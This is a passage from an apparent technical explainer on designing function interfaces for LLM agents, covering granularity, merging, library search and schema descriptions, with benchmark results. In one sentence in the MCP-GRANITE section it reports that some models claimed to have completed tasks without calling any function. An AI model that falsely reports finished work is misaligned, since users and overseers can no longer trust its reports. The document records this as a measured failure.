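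In one scenario, the user wants to secure a house for the night. The agent has to put the living room in night mode, lock the doors, turn on the camera's night vision, check a door sensor, review recent events and create a rule that sounds an alarm if a door opens after 11 p.m. The reference solution takes eight calls with the single-purpose functions, three with the task-level functions, and five with either of the two broadest designs.

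Nine models attempted each scenario three times with each interface, for a total of 8,748 runs. The models ranged from FunctionGemma, with 268 million parameters, to GPT-OSS, with 20.9 billion.

| Interface | Task completion | Selection F1 | Argument accuracy | Runs with no call | Runs ending in an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 single-purpose functions | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 10.2% | 12.9% |
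| 4 task-level functions | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| 2 functions, read and write | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 14.6% | 14.1% |
| 1 function | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 28.2% | 15.8% |

Eight of the nine models completed the most tasks with the four task-level functions. The exception, Mistral-Nemo, did slightly better with single-purpose ones.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for the language model's size, how heavily it was compressed, the domain and the difficulty. Compared with single-purpose functions, task-level functions multiplied the odds of completing a task by 1.36 (confidence interval 1.12 to 1.66), and the single function reduced the odds by 22%. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying them by 1.36 raises a completion rate of 0.42 (odds of 0.72) to about 0.50 (odds of 0.98). The adjustment changes little because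 every model attempted every scenario with every interface.

Among runs in which the agent called a function, selection improved steadily as the number of available functions fell. Dividing each interface's F1 score by the share of its runs that made a call gives about 0.66, 0.74, 0.83 and 0.88, from the finest interface to the coarsest. The single function's unadjusted score was only 0.63 because a run with no call has an F1 of zero, and such runs were much more common with that interface.

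The most striking failures were runs in which the model never called an available function. When given one function, some models reported that they had completed the task without doing anything, while others tried to call functions that did not exist, using names they had memorised. FunctionGemma and xLAM-2, two of the weakest models tested, were affected most.

The results by model size are less informative. Three models had fewer than 8 billion parameters, and six had 8 billion or more.

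| Interface | Completion, models under 8 billion | Completion, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Task-level | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Read and write | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| One function | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Small models gained 7.0 percentage points from the task-level functions, and larger ones 6.6. Paschalides and colleagues conclude that small models benefit more from moderate merging, but a difference of 0.4 points is weak evidence for that when one group has only three models.

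The model mattered more than the interface. Averaged over the four interfaces, Qwen3 (14.8 billion parameters) completed 76% of its tasks and FunctionGemma 19%. The researchers point out that Llama 3.2 (3.2 billion parameters) did better with its best interface than GPT-OSS did with an unsuitable one. But 55.6% of GPT-OSS's runs ended in an error, mostly because it wrote malformed calls, and Llama also beat it when both had task-level functions (0.61 against 0.44). The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a good interface can make up for a smaller model.

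### How far the result reaches

Argument accuracy was lowest with single-purpose functions, at 0.20, even though their arguments are the simplest. Much of this probably comes from the scoring, since missing calls count as wrong arguments and single-purpose functions need more calls. On the river question, an agent that made two correct calls to `get_station_mean` and then stopped would score 6 out of 24, or 0.25, although every value it wrote was right. Llama 3.2 averaged 2.0 calls per scenario and Qwen3, the most successful model, averaged 3.7, while the hardest scenarios needed nine or ten. Task-level functions may therefore have doubled argument accuracy mostly by reducing the number of missing calls.

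Choosing the right function can be a larger problem than filling in its arguments, although Paschalides and colleagues conclude that arguments are the main bottleneck. *AgentFlux* (2025), a project on agents that run on users' own devices, tested the two tasks separately by splitting each step into two requests to a model. A local model scored 16% when it did both. The score rose to 60.8% when GPT-5-mini chose the function and the local model supplied the arguments, but only to 28.8% when they swapped roles. Which task is the larger problem probably depends on the model and on how similar the functions are.

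The four-function design also needed the fewest calls in the night security scenario. Its function `set_room_mode` combines several device settings, so the design merged steps as well as regrouping them. The harness stopped every agent after ten turns, which left almost no room for a mistake when a scenario needed nine or ten calls, unless the model made several in one turn. Some of the apparent benefit of having four functions could therefore come from needing fewer calls.

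Other features of the experiment limit how widely the result applies. The researchers designed only one interface by hand per level in each domain, so a clumsy single function or an especially good set of four could shift the averages. They compressed the models to fit on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The simulated servers returned fixed responses, so the agents never had to deal with a slow sensor or unexpected data. The experiment is good evidence that granularity matters for small local models and that one function for everything is risky, but it does not establish that four is the best number for other systems.

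### Regrouping operations without saving calls

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, tested the effect of regrouping alone. They simulated 168 operations in 12 domains, such as home heating, car navigation and calendars, and wrote 2,748 requests that each needed one to six operations. They rewrote the functions in up to 32 ways. Software translated each call back into the original operations, so rewriting the functions did not change what a task required. They tested nine open models on every version and two closed models, GLM-5.3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, on 13.

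Merging all the functions in a domain into one lowered success by a median of 19 points across the open models. Splitting functions made little difference, even when it produced more than ten times as many functions. In the river example, splitting would mean replacing `get_station_mean` with separate functions for nitrate, nitrite and phosphate.

The cost of merging depended heavily on how the merged function took its arguments. Liu and colleagues compared three forms, which would look like this for `river`:

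```text
Flat:    {"operation": "station_mean",
          "station_mean::station_id": "RV-01",
          "station_mean::substance": "nitrate",
          "station_mean::year": 2025}

Nested:  {"operation": "station_mean",
          "arguments": {"station_id": "RV-01", "substance": "nitrate", "year": 2025}}

Union:   {"station_mean": {"station_id": "RV-01", "substance": "nitrate", "year": 2025}}
```

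The table gives the success rate of each of four models with separate functions, and the change in percentage points when one function replaced all the functions in a domain.

| Model | Separate functions | Flat | Nested | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | −1 | −64 | −2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | −41 | −45 | −74 |

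The nested form is compact, but it lowered every model's score by at least 19 points. This is probably because its schema lists all the operations' arguments together without showing which belong to which operation. The standard schema keyword `oneOf` could show this, but the researchers left it out because the software that reads models' calls does not support it reliably.

Many failures came from the form of the call. In the river example, an agent would make this mistake by calling `station_mean` directly when the only available function was `river`. When the researchers let the software run such calls anyway, Qwen3-30B-A3B's success with the flat form rose by 69 points. The model had chosen the right operations but put their names in the wrong place. Some of the calls to nonexistent functions in MCP-GRANITE may have had the same cause. Adding one sentence that explained how to call the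 merged function recovered 28 of the 41 points Qwen3-4B had lost.

Reliability also depends on which operations share a function. In another test, Liu and colleagues divided all 168 operations among 12 merged functions, grouping them either by domain or at random. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 60% of the requests with the domain groups and 14% with the random ones. Seven of the eight models did better with the domain groups, by 6 to 46 percentage points. The names of the merged functions mattered much less.

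Newer models handled merging better, but only under some conditions. The Qwen3.5 models lost at most 6 points with the flat form in the main experiment, where the harness rejected invalid calls with an error message and let the model try again. When the researchers rewrote the functions of four existing benchmarks and did not allow retries, full merging lowered Qwen3.5-27B's scores by 16 to 67 points. The two closed models were also sensitive to the interface. Each one's success varied by 32 points across the versions it tried, and both did worst when they had to handle the operations of all 12 domains at once.

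### Fusing steps into one call

Anthropic advises developers to build a few functions around important tasks rather than simply wrap the endpoints of an existing API. For example, a developer could replace `list_users`, `list_events` and `create_event` with `schedule_event`, which finds a free time and books it. A single `get_customer_context` function could replace three that fetch a customer's record, transactions and notes. Ordinary programs can go through long lists easily, but everything a function returns to a model takes up some of the limited text the model can process at once. Combining steps keeps intermediate results out of the conversation and gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

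This agrees with the success of the task-level functions in MCP-GRANITE, although the designs differ. With MCP-GRANITE's `manage_automation`, the model has to choose an operation through the `action` argument, while `schedule_event` combines several operations into one and requires no such choice. Anthropic reports that revising its internal Slack and Asana functions improved results on held-out tasks, but it does not separate the effect of merging functions from that of the other revisions.

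Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, measured what happens when functions do more of the work. Their agents looked for the causes of 375 faults in three online systems, each made up of many small programs that depend on one another. The researchers wrote 24 functions: six fetch measurements, twelve check the measurements for anything unusual, and six diagnose the fault, mostly by returning a ranked list of suspects. In a separate condition, the agent had no predefined functions and wrote its own analysis in Python. The results are for Qwen3.7-Plus, the strongest of the four models they tested.

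| What the agent could use | Faulty program ranked first | Type of fault identified | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that fetch measurements | 52.7% | 24.3% | 51.4 |
| Functions that analyse them | 68.8% | 44.4% | 52.8 |
| Functions that diagnose | 82.8% | 45.6% | 35.8 |
| All 24 functions | 78.0% | 49.0% | 48.8 |
| Python only | 85.4% | 41.4% | 88.6 |

Of the three kinds of function, those that did the most work gave the best results and took the least time. The difference was largest in the biggest system, a ticket-booking service with 64 programs, where the agent found the fault in 28.3% of cases with measurements alone and 77.1% with the diagnostic functions. In 30.1% of its attempts on that system with measurements alone, the agent never considered the faulty program.

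Qwen3.7-Plus found slightly more faults by writing Python than by calling the diagnostic functions, but it took more than twice as long. The three weaker models did worse with Python than with any set of functions the researchers gave them. As with text-to-SQL, the value of predefined functions depends on how well the model can do the work without them.

Adding smaller analysis functions to the diagnostic ones did not always help the agent. With both, it sometimes gave up a correct suspect because another program looked more unusual. It abandoned a correct first suspect in 9.3% of runs and corrected a wrong one in only 3.8%, compared with 4.2% and 2.7% with the diagnostic functions alone. The smaller functions did help the agent identify the type of fault, which the ranking of suspects does not determine.

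The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, gained nothing from the diagnostic functions because it hardly used them. When all 24 functions were available, it called a diagnostic one in 0.8% of its runs. Its accuracy was 45.7%, compared with 59.6% without the diagnostic functions. The extra functions led to longer runs and more invalid calls.

### Tests with stronger models

No published experiment appears to have varied how much each function does while testing the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. The closest evidence comes from models a generation or so older.

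*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark in which agents act on information in images, offers the same capabilities in several versions, from 511 functions down to 30 broad ones. The success rates of GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5-397B differed little between versions, with no clear pattern, but the number of steps varied more. GPT-5.4 averaged 27.8 steps with 511 functions and 23.3 with 30, while Qwen averaged 50.4 with 511, 45.5 with 165 and 61.4 with 30.

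This suggests that granularity matters less for stronger models, but the test may not have been sensitive enough to show an effect. About half of both models' failures in the main benchmark came from misreading images, which regrouping functions cannot prevent. The step counts with 511 functions also match those from the benchmark's main runs, so the test may have used the same setup, in which agents looked up functions as needed and called them from Python code. If so, the models did not have to choose among 511 definitions at once.

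In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) compared interfaces for agents that fix software bugs. One version gave the agent only `bash`, an extremely broad function that runs a command line and can do almost anything on a computer. Another added small functions for searching, viewing and editing files, all of which the agent could already do with `bash`. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3Coder-30B each fixed a similar share of the 65 bugs with either version.

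The small functions did make success more repeatable. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest of the three models, the chance that nine attempts at the same bug would all succeed rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. The other two models gained 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the number of attempts counted. A broad function can therefore match small ones on average but be less dependable. Models have also seen a great deal of `bash` in their training data, so its success is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar function like `river`.

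### Which steps to fuse

Programmers can safely combine steps into one function if the steps always occur together and need no decision in between. Comparing the river stations meets both conditions, because the agent has to get the same statistic for every station whatever the first results are. The authority could write `rank_stations(substance, year, statistic)`, which excludes the rejected samples, calculates eight values and sorts them, so the agent could no longer omit RV-08. The substance, year and statistic have to remain arguments because they come from the user's question.

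Creating an alert should remain a separate function, even if users often ask for one after a comparison, because whether to create it, and at what threshold, depends on the results and on what the user wants. Similarly, if Anthropic's `schedule_event` always books the first free time, it suits users who don't mind when they meet, but other users need an argument for their preferred times or a chance to choose from several.

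Some arguments are better left out of a function. In the fault experiment, one diagnostic function let the model narrow the period it examined. Qwen3-235B-A22B did so in about a third of its calls to that function, and the accuracy of the first suspect fell from 83% to 53%. If an argument's right value does not depend on the user's question, programmers can set it in the code, just as the authority's query always excludes rejected samples.

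Logs of past calls can show which steps occur together, but not whether the agent has to make a decision between them. In *CIPO*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated sequences of calls in successful runs on a benchmark of long tasks, and found several that occurred more than 100 times. Most of the frequent sequences could not run as fixed pipelines because the agent had to choose one of several results, supply a new value or recover from a failure partway through. They also compared small and composite functions at the same points in a task. The composite function was better in 37% of cases, the small one in 21%, and in the rest they were about equal.

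They kept both small and composite functions and trained the model to choose between them. They also designed the composite functions to leave the model some control. If a step returns several candidates, the model can specify how to select one. If a step fails, the function stops and returns what it has done so far, and the model can continue with the small functions. Developers who can't train the model can still copy these features, but they should be careful about keeping both kinds of function, because overlapping functions can lead a model away from a good result or confuse a weak model, as the fault experiment showed.

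When steps occur together often but not always, the costs give a rough guide. Suppose that in a share *q* of conversations, the agent reads a station's mean and then asks for its open alerts. Fusing the two reads saves a turn, worth *t* tokens, in those conversations. In the others, it adds *w* tokens of unwanted results. Fusing reduces the total cost if

*q*·*t* > (1 − *q*)·*w*, or *q* > *w*/(*t* + *w*).

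If a turn uses 3,000 tokens and the list of alerts takes 500, combining the two functions saves tokens once the agent needs both results in more than about 14% of conversations. The formula applies only to functions that read data, because the consequences of an unwanted alert or sampling visit outweigh saving a few tokens.

Fusing functions also reduces the library's coverage, because a function that does more answers a narrower range of questions. For instance, `rank_stations` cannot return the latest reading at RV-03. *AgentSM* (2026), a system that answers questions from databases, limits this problem by fusing functions only if agents use them together in the same phase of work, such as exploring the data or checking a result, and by capping the size of a fused function.

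The effect of a design varies so much between models that developers have to test candidates with the model they plan to use. Liu and colleagues found that a small sample can be enough. When they ran about 100 of the 2,748 requests on each version, the versions ranked in nearly the same order as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means the same order. Short test instructions written from the function definitions, with one operation each, gave a correlation of only 0.57, because models often handled an interface well in a single call but failed in a longer task. The river authority could therefore compare its designs on 100 questions from its own users. With the newest models, however, many versions differed by only a few points, and a sample of that size ranked them less reliably.

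## Reusing functions and managing a large library

`get_station_mean` takes the station, substance and year as arguments, so with 8 stations, 3 substances and 10 years of data it can return 240 different means from one query. A function written only to look up the nitrate level at RV-08 in 2025, such as `get_rv08_nitrate_2025`, would be easy to test but could return only that one number.

### What makes a function reusable

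A reusable function must take arguments in place of fixed values, and it must not depend on the task it was written for. Suppose the authority first wrote `get_station_mean` for its annual report, and the code took the year, 2025, from the report's settings. An agent answering a question about 2023 would get the 2025 figure, with no error message. A function that relies on an earlier call to select the station can also return the wrong figure without an error.

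A function should also return the same field names and units every time, because later steps depend on them. This matters most when the model writes a program that calls several functions, since it has to write the code that handles a result before it has seen one. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three open models on 119 tasks of this kind, with and without a short description of the data each function returned. Without the descriptions, the models were told only that they would get a dictionary or a list, and success fell from 89.1% to 66.4% for Gemma-4-26B and from 55.5% to 16.0% for Nemotron-3-Nano. Qwen3.8-27B, the strongest of the three, fell only from 99.2% to 97.5%. Such descriptions are useful only if the function's results continue to match them.

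Reuse leaves programmers with less to check. Suppose 20 functions each repeat the line that excludes rejected samples, and a programmer has a 5% chance of forgetting it each time. The chance that at least one function is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If all 20 functions use one shared query, the chance is 5%, but an error in that query affects every answer.

On average, 5% of the functions are wrong whether or not they share code, so sharing does not by itself make answers more accurate. Sharing saves work because an hour spent testing the shared query benefits all 20 functions, and one correction fixes them all. But changing the query for one function can break the other 19, so programmers have to rerun the tests for all 20.

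### One function per request, or a merged library

Libraries tend to grow in response to requests. If programmers add a function for each request, many of these functions will never run again, like the one-off queries at the bank that Jivani and colleagues studied. Others will nearly duplicate an existing function under a slightly different name.

*ToolLibGen* (2025), a Salesforce AI Research project, created functions at a much larger scale, starting from questions in science, mathematics and medicine that came with worked solutions. GPT-5 turned the reusable steps of each solution into Python functions, and GPT-4.1 then tried to solve the original question with them. If a function did not help, GPT-5 rewrote it using the record of the failed attempt, up to three times.

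The system then sorted the functions by topic. GPT-5 built a tree of topics from 1,000 randomly chosen functions, with broad subjects such as physics near the root and narrow ones such as kinematics at the leaves. It adjusted the tree as it worked through the remaining functions in batches of 200, and assigned each function to one or more of the narrowest topics.

Finally, one agent read all the functions in a topic, planned how to combine them and wrote a smaller set of general ones. In a single pass, it often overlooked many of the originals, so the library lost their capabilities. A second agent therefore had GPT-4.1 answer the source questions with the merged functions, and sent corrections back to the first agent.

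| Subject | Source questions | Separate functions | Merged functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 33,000 | 48,000 | 3,100 |
| Mathematics | 103,000 | 175,000 | 8,900 |
| Medicine | 100,000 | 142,000 | 5,800 |

No model can read 175,000 definitions at once, so the agent describes what it needs in a short query, and software returns the five functions whose descriptions are closest in meaning. A search counted as successful if it returned a function made from the question at hand, or the merged function that had replaced it. As the number of source questions rose from 1,000 to 20,000, the success rate fell sharply with separate functions and stayed high with merged ones. For a question about an unfair die, searching the separate functions returned a related function that didn't help, while searching the merged library returned the general function for binomial probabilities that the question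 needed.

Some of this gain arises because five results are a larger share of a small library than of a big one, and because a merged function is the right result for many more queries. Final-answer accuracy is a better test. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the three subjects, for source questions and for new ones from a different dataset.

| Model | Source: no functions | Source: separate | Source: merged | New: no functions | New: separate | New: merged |
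|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 57.1 | 57.2 | 60.6 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 46.6 | 55.0 | 62.1 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 53.5 | 61.4 | 52.8 | 54.2 | 56.3 |

Merging functions raised scores by 7 to 8 points over separate functions on the source questions and by 2 to 3 points on new ones. Separate functions barely improved GPT-4.1's score on new questions. Sorting them by topic without merging helped GPT-4.1 only a little on the source questions (65.5%). The source-question scores without functions are probably too low, because the researchers chose science and medicine questions that a model had already failed to answer without functions. This does not affect the comparison between separate and merged functions.

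The researchers also examined 50 wrong answers that GPT-4.1 gave in mathematics with the merged library, and found four types of error:

- Retrieval errors, in which the search returned no useful function.
- Selection errors, in which the search returned a suitable function but the model chose another.
- Parameter errors, in which the model entered wrong values.
- Analysis errors, in which the model trusted its own reasoning over the information the function gave it.

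Analysis errors were the most common. Many of the problems were too complex for a function to answer directly, so the model had to work out how the function's result helped, and it often ignored the result. Tidying the library further would not correct this.

### Functions built from published research code

The functions in ToolLibGen are mostly short calculations. A medical image analysis may need trained models and large software packages, and often depends on data that hospitals cannot release. Researchers increasingly publish code with their papers, and *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolMaker, a system that uses GPT-4o to turn this code into functions.

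The user gives ToolMaker a short description of the task, the address of the code, and a list of arguments with an example value for each. An agent first installs the code in a Docker container, an isolated software environment that can run on other machines. ToolMaker records every command that changes the container so it can rebuild the same environment later. This avoids a common problem with research code, which may run only on a computer set up like its author's. The agent then explores the code, and the model plans and writes a Python function.

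To check the function, ToolMaker restores the container to its freshly installed state and runs the function with the example values. The model judges whether the result is plausible and looks for error messages. If something is wrong, an agent inspects the files left behind to find the cause, and the model rewrites the function. The model also writes a short summary of the failed attempt to avoid repeating it. This process repeats until the model accepts the result.

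That check depends on one example and on the model's own judgement, so a function that works only for the example values could pass. The researchers evaluated ToolMaker on 15 tasks, mostly from medicine, using over 100 unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a function's results. ToolMaker implemented 12 of the 15 tasks (80%) correctly. A newer model would probably do better, but anyone who wants to rely on such a function still needs tests that were not designed around a single example. Tests of the code also cannot show that the published method was sound, which is a concern because Wu and colleagues found faults in the published eye analysis.

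### How definitions fill the context

The definition of every function the model can see takes up space in its context. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, five common MCP servers with a total of 58 functions use about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked anything. Slack's 11 functions take up 21,000 of those tokens, and GitHub's 35 take up 26,000. According to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026), the definitions of more than 2,000 functions at PayPal would use 140,200 tokens, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token context. The number of functions is a poor guide to the space they need, since Slack's definitions average about 1,900 tokens each and PayPal's fewer than 100.

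The harness resends the definitions with every request. If the river authority's agent also had those 58 functions and looked up the eight stations one at a time, its nine requests would include a total of 495,000 tokens of definitions. Prompt caching, a discount on text that the company's servers have recently processed, makes this cheaper but does not free any space in the context window.

### How similar functions cause mistakes

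Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, 2025) measured how much harder it is to choose the right function when related ones are added to a small set. They took 200 cases, with an average of 2.7 functions each, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test. One model wrote new requests similar to each original, and another wrote a function to answer each new request. After the researchers removed functions equivalent to the originals, the cases had an average of 5.6 functions.

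All nine models scored 1% to 8% lower on the original requests. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 0.975 to 0.965, and the much smaller Granite 3.1 8B fell from 0.945 to 0.870. Depending on the model, 23% to 56% of the new failures came from choosing the wrong function, and 23% to 71% from giving the right function wrong values.

Some of these failures would not have harmed a user. When asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one agent called a function that returned the whole league table instead of one that returned a single team's position. The researchers graded only the call, so they counted this as an error, although the table contains the answer.

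Adding unrelated functions reduces accuracy much less than adding related ones. In one experiment, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested models on 31 cases with only the relevant functions, and then with 128 functions, most of them from unrelated subjects. Accuracy with ordinary function calls fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points. In Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's study, adding about three related functions lowered accuracy by an average of 3.7 points. The two studies used different models and cases, but the comparison suggests that the similarity of the functions matters more than their number.

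In two scientific benchmarks, agents sometimes did worse with a larger library. *EarthVerse* (2026) tests agents on questions about natural hazards and the Earth's systems. Expanding its set from 6 functions to 170 lowered the main score by 9.8 points and increased token use by 19%. The decline was not steady, so the number of functions cannot be the whole explanation. The added functions offered different ways of doing almost the same analysis, with different assumptions about units or averaging, and agents sometimes treated the results as if they were comparable. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), increasing a library from 100 to 500 functions also sometimes lowered accuracy. Similar functions, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, can push the right one out of the search results. Even if the search returns the right function, the model still has to distinguish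 it from similar ones.

Suppose that 40 river authorities pool their functions, and each contributes its own version of the same eight. The model would have to choose from 320 functions, including 40 versions of `get_station_mean` that differ only in the region they cover. A single version of each function, with an extra argument for the authority, would do the same work and reduce the library to eight functions. The model would still have to name the right authority, but it could choose from a fixed list that the schema enforces.

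### Searching the library on demand

If a library is still large after merging, the harness can show the model only part of it. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes how this works for Claude:

1. With every request, the developer sends all the definitions to Anthropic and marks most of them as deferred. The model sees only a search function and the few functions the developer keeps loaded. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most used.
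2. When the model needs something else, it calls the search function with a few words or a text pattern, such as "nitrate station average".
3. Anthropic's server compares the query with the names, descriptions and arguments of the deferred functions. It returns up to five matches, unless the model asks for more.
4. The server adds the full definitions of those matches to the conversation, and the model chooses one and calls it.
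5. The definitions stay in the conversation, so the model doesn't need to search for them again.

One request can include up to 10,000 deferred functions. OpenAI offers a similar search for GPT-5.4 and later models. In OpenAI's version, developers can group functions, and the model at first sees only each group's name and description. OpenAI recommends fewer than 10 functions per group.

Anthropic reports that its search typically reduces the tokens used for definitions by more than 85%. In its internal tests with large libraries, search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and of the newer Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. It removed a similar share of each model's failures, about 49% for Opus 4 and 42% for Opus 4.5. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, tested selective loading with three families of models and found that it saved about 4,000 tokens without meaningfully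 reducing the share of needed functions the models received.

Rai compared loading everything with a version in which Qwen3.8-27B searched for functions and called them from short programs.

| Functions in the library | All loaded: success | All loaded: tokens per task | Search and programs: success | Search and programs: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 90% | 16,076 | 100% | 4,112 |
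| 200 | 80% | 148,047 | 100% | 7,766 |
| 2,000 | 0% | – | 90% | 11,942 |

With 2,000 functions, the definitions no longer fit in the model's context, so the agent could not run. Each row covers only ten tasks, so the difference between 80% and 90% is one task. The programs also saved tokens by keeping intermediate results out of the conversation, and the experiment does not separate their effect from the search's.

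### When the search misses the right function

When a model sees only the functions a search returns, it can fail because the search missed one it needed. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) measured this by giving models a shortlist of 16 functions from libraries of up to 2,048. When the search treated the largest library as one long list, the shortlist contained the functions the task needed 19.4% of the time, so no model could succeed more often than that. Narrowing the library by connector first, meaning the outside service a function belongs to, raised that share to 77.8%.

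When the search fails to find a function, the effect on users is the same as if the function did not exist. In the earlier example with 70% coverage, if the search found the right function for only 77.8% of the covered questions, effective coverage would fall to about 54%. If the system refused all other questions, the share of questions answered correctly would fall from 68.6% to about 53%.

The model may not notice the problem. When nothing matches a query, Anthropic's search returns an empty list rather than an error, so the model has to decide whether to search again, tell the user that the system can't help, or use another function instead. A second search often works. In another of Rai's designs, a simpler search supplied candidate functions, and a small model chose among them before the main model started. The recall of that search was 0.65 with 200 functions and 0.44 with 2,000. The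 agent still completed nine of ten tasks with 2,000 functions because it could go back and search the whole library.

The agent needs a limit on these attempts. An earlier version could keep asking for more functions, and some tasks reached 23 calls and 900,000 tokens. With 2,000 functions, that version succeeded on 40% of the tasks and averaged 223 seconds. Rai then let the agent search the whole library again, and after that ask for more functions at most twice. Success rose to 90%, and the average time fell to 16 seconds.

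The length of the shortlist involves a trade-off. The probability that the agent gets the right function is the probability that the shortlist contains it, multiplied by the probability that the model then chooses it. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off at Meta in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* For each of 120 requests, they searched a library of 370 functions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose one function from the shortlist.

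| Functions shown | Right function on the list | Chosen when on the list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| About 2, varying with the request | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The longest list gave the best overall result, even though the model chose less accurately from it. Part of that drop comes from how accuracy is measured, since the longer list also includes the right function for harder requests, where the short lists leave it out. Many of the alternatives were also near-duplicates, such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, and a well-kept library would contain only one of them.

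Better search methods help, but a larger library is still harder to search. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), every method's selection F1 fell as the library grew from about 4,000 functions to 8,000 and then 16,000, including that of the method the researchers trained for this task. Clearer function names and descriptions also make searches more successful.

### Claude Code's function set

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had about 20 functions in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026). The team regularly reviews whether it needs them all, and sets a high bar for new ones because each gives the model another option to consider.

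The team also removes functions that no longer suit newer models. Early versions had a function for keeping a to-do list, and the harness added a reminder about the list every five turns because the model kept losing track of its tasks. Later models treated the reminders as instructions to stick to the list, even when the plan needed to change. The team replaced the function with one that lets several agents share and update tasks.

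However, the team sometimes prefers to add a function. To get Claude to ask users clearer questions, it first added an argument to the function that presents a finished plan. This confused the model, because the user's answers could contradict the plan. Asking Claude to write its questions in a fixed text format also proved unreliable, so the team wrote a separate function, which worked. For questions about Claude Code itself, the team instead uses a second agent that reads the documentation in its own conversation and returns only the answer, so the main agent gains an ability without a new function.

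These are one team's judgements, and it published no measurements to support them. The library is also larger than the set of functions the model starts with. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, counted 43 functions in Claude Code, of which only a core set loads at first, and the model searches for the others. OpenAI's Codex defers loading functions from MCP servers by default, and an agent called Hermes switches to search when the definitions of outside functions would take up more than 10% of the context. GitHub's Copilot CLI starts with its built-in functions and searches for the rest.

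### Is there a maximum number?

Anthropic's documentation, which now covers Claude Fable 5.2, still warns that Claude chooses less accurately once it has more than 30 to 50 functions available, but it gives no data for this range. Some evidence for such a limit comes from older, smaller models. In *HumanMCP* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash found the right function for 98.4% of 500 requests when it had 10 functions, and for 88.2% when it had 100. GPT-4o-mini also scored 88.2% with 100.

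The newer results do not support a fixed maximum number of functions. Models lost only 2.3 points with 128 mostly unrelated functions, but a few similar functions were enough to cause errors in Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's test and in the one at Meta. The tests of library size described here either predate Fable 5.2 or used smaller open models, so they cannot show whether the range of 30 to 50 functions applies to Fable 5.2.

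Token counts give a firmer rule, because a model cannot use definitions that do not fit in its context. Anthropic suggests considering function search once a system has 10 or more functions or its definitions exceed 10,000 tokens. The river authority has eight short definitions, so it can load them all. As it adds functions, it can rerun the same user questions, see which functions the model calls by mistake, and merge or rename those before limiting the total number.

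## Names, descriptions and schemas

The model sees a function's definition but not its code, so the description is part of the prompt as well as documentation. Changing one sentence in it can change which function the model calls and what values it passes, even though the code stays the same.

The description of `get_station_mean` gives the unit as mg/l but doesn't specify whether this is the mass of the whole nitrate ion or only of the nitrogen in it. Laboratories differ in which they report. The nitrate figure is about 4.4 times the nitrogen figure, because nitrogen makes up 14 of the ion's relative mass of about 62.

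Suppose the authority's laboratory reports nitrogen, and a user asks whether RV-08 stayed below 25 mg/l of nitrate in 2025. The model makes a valid call, gets 6.8 and answers yes. The right answer is no, because 6.8 mg/l of nitrogen corresponds to 30.1 mg/l of nitrate. The omission doesn't affect which station was highest, since all eight figures use the same scale, so a test that asked only for rankings wouldn't reveal it.

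### A poor definition and a better one

A programmer in a hurry might have written this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_data",
  "description": "Gets station data.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "station": {"type": "string"},
      "type": {"type": "string"},
      "period": {"type": "string"}
    }
  }
}
```

A model could reasonably use `get_data` for means, peaks or alerts. It could enter either a substance or a statistic as the `type`, and "2025", "last year" or "summer" as the `period`. This version leaves much less to guess:

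```json
{
  "name": "get_station_mean",
  "description": "Returns the mean concentration of one substance at one station over one calendar year, from accepted samples only. For the highest single reading, use get_station_peak. Nitrate and nitrite are in mg/l of nitrogen (N), phosphate in mg/l of phosphorus (P). To convert nitrate from N to NO3, multiply by 4.43. To compare stations, call it once for each station.",
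  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "station_id": {"type": "string", "enum": ["RV-01", "RV-02", "RV-03", "RV-04", "RV-05", "RV-06", "RV-07", "RV-08"]},
      "substance": {"type": "string", "enum": ["nitrate_as_n", "nitrite_as_n", "phosphate_as_p"]},
      "year": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 2016, "maximum": 2025}
    },
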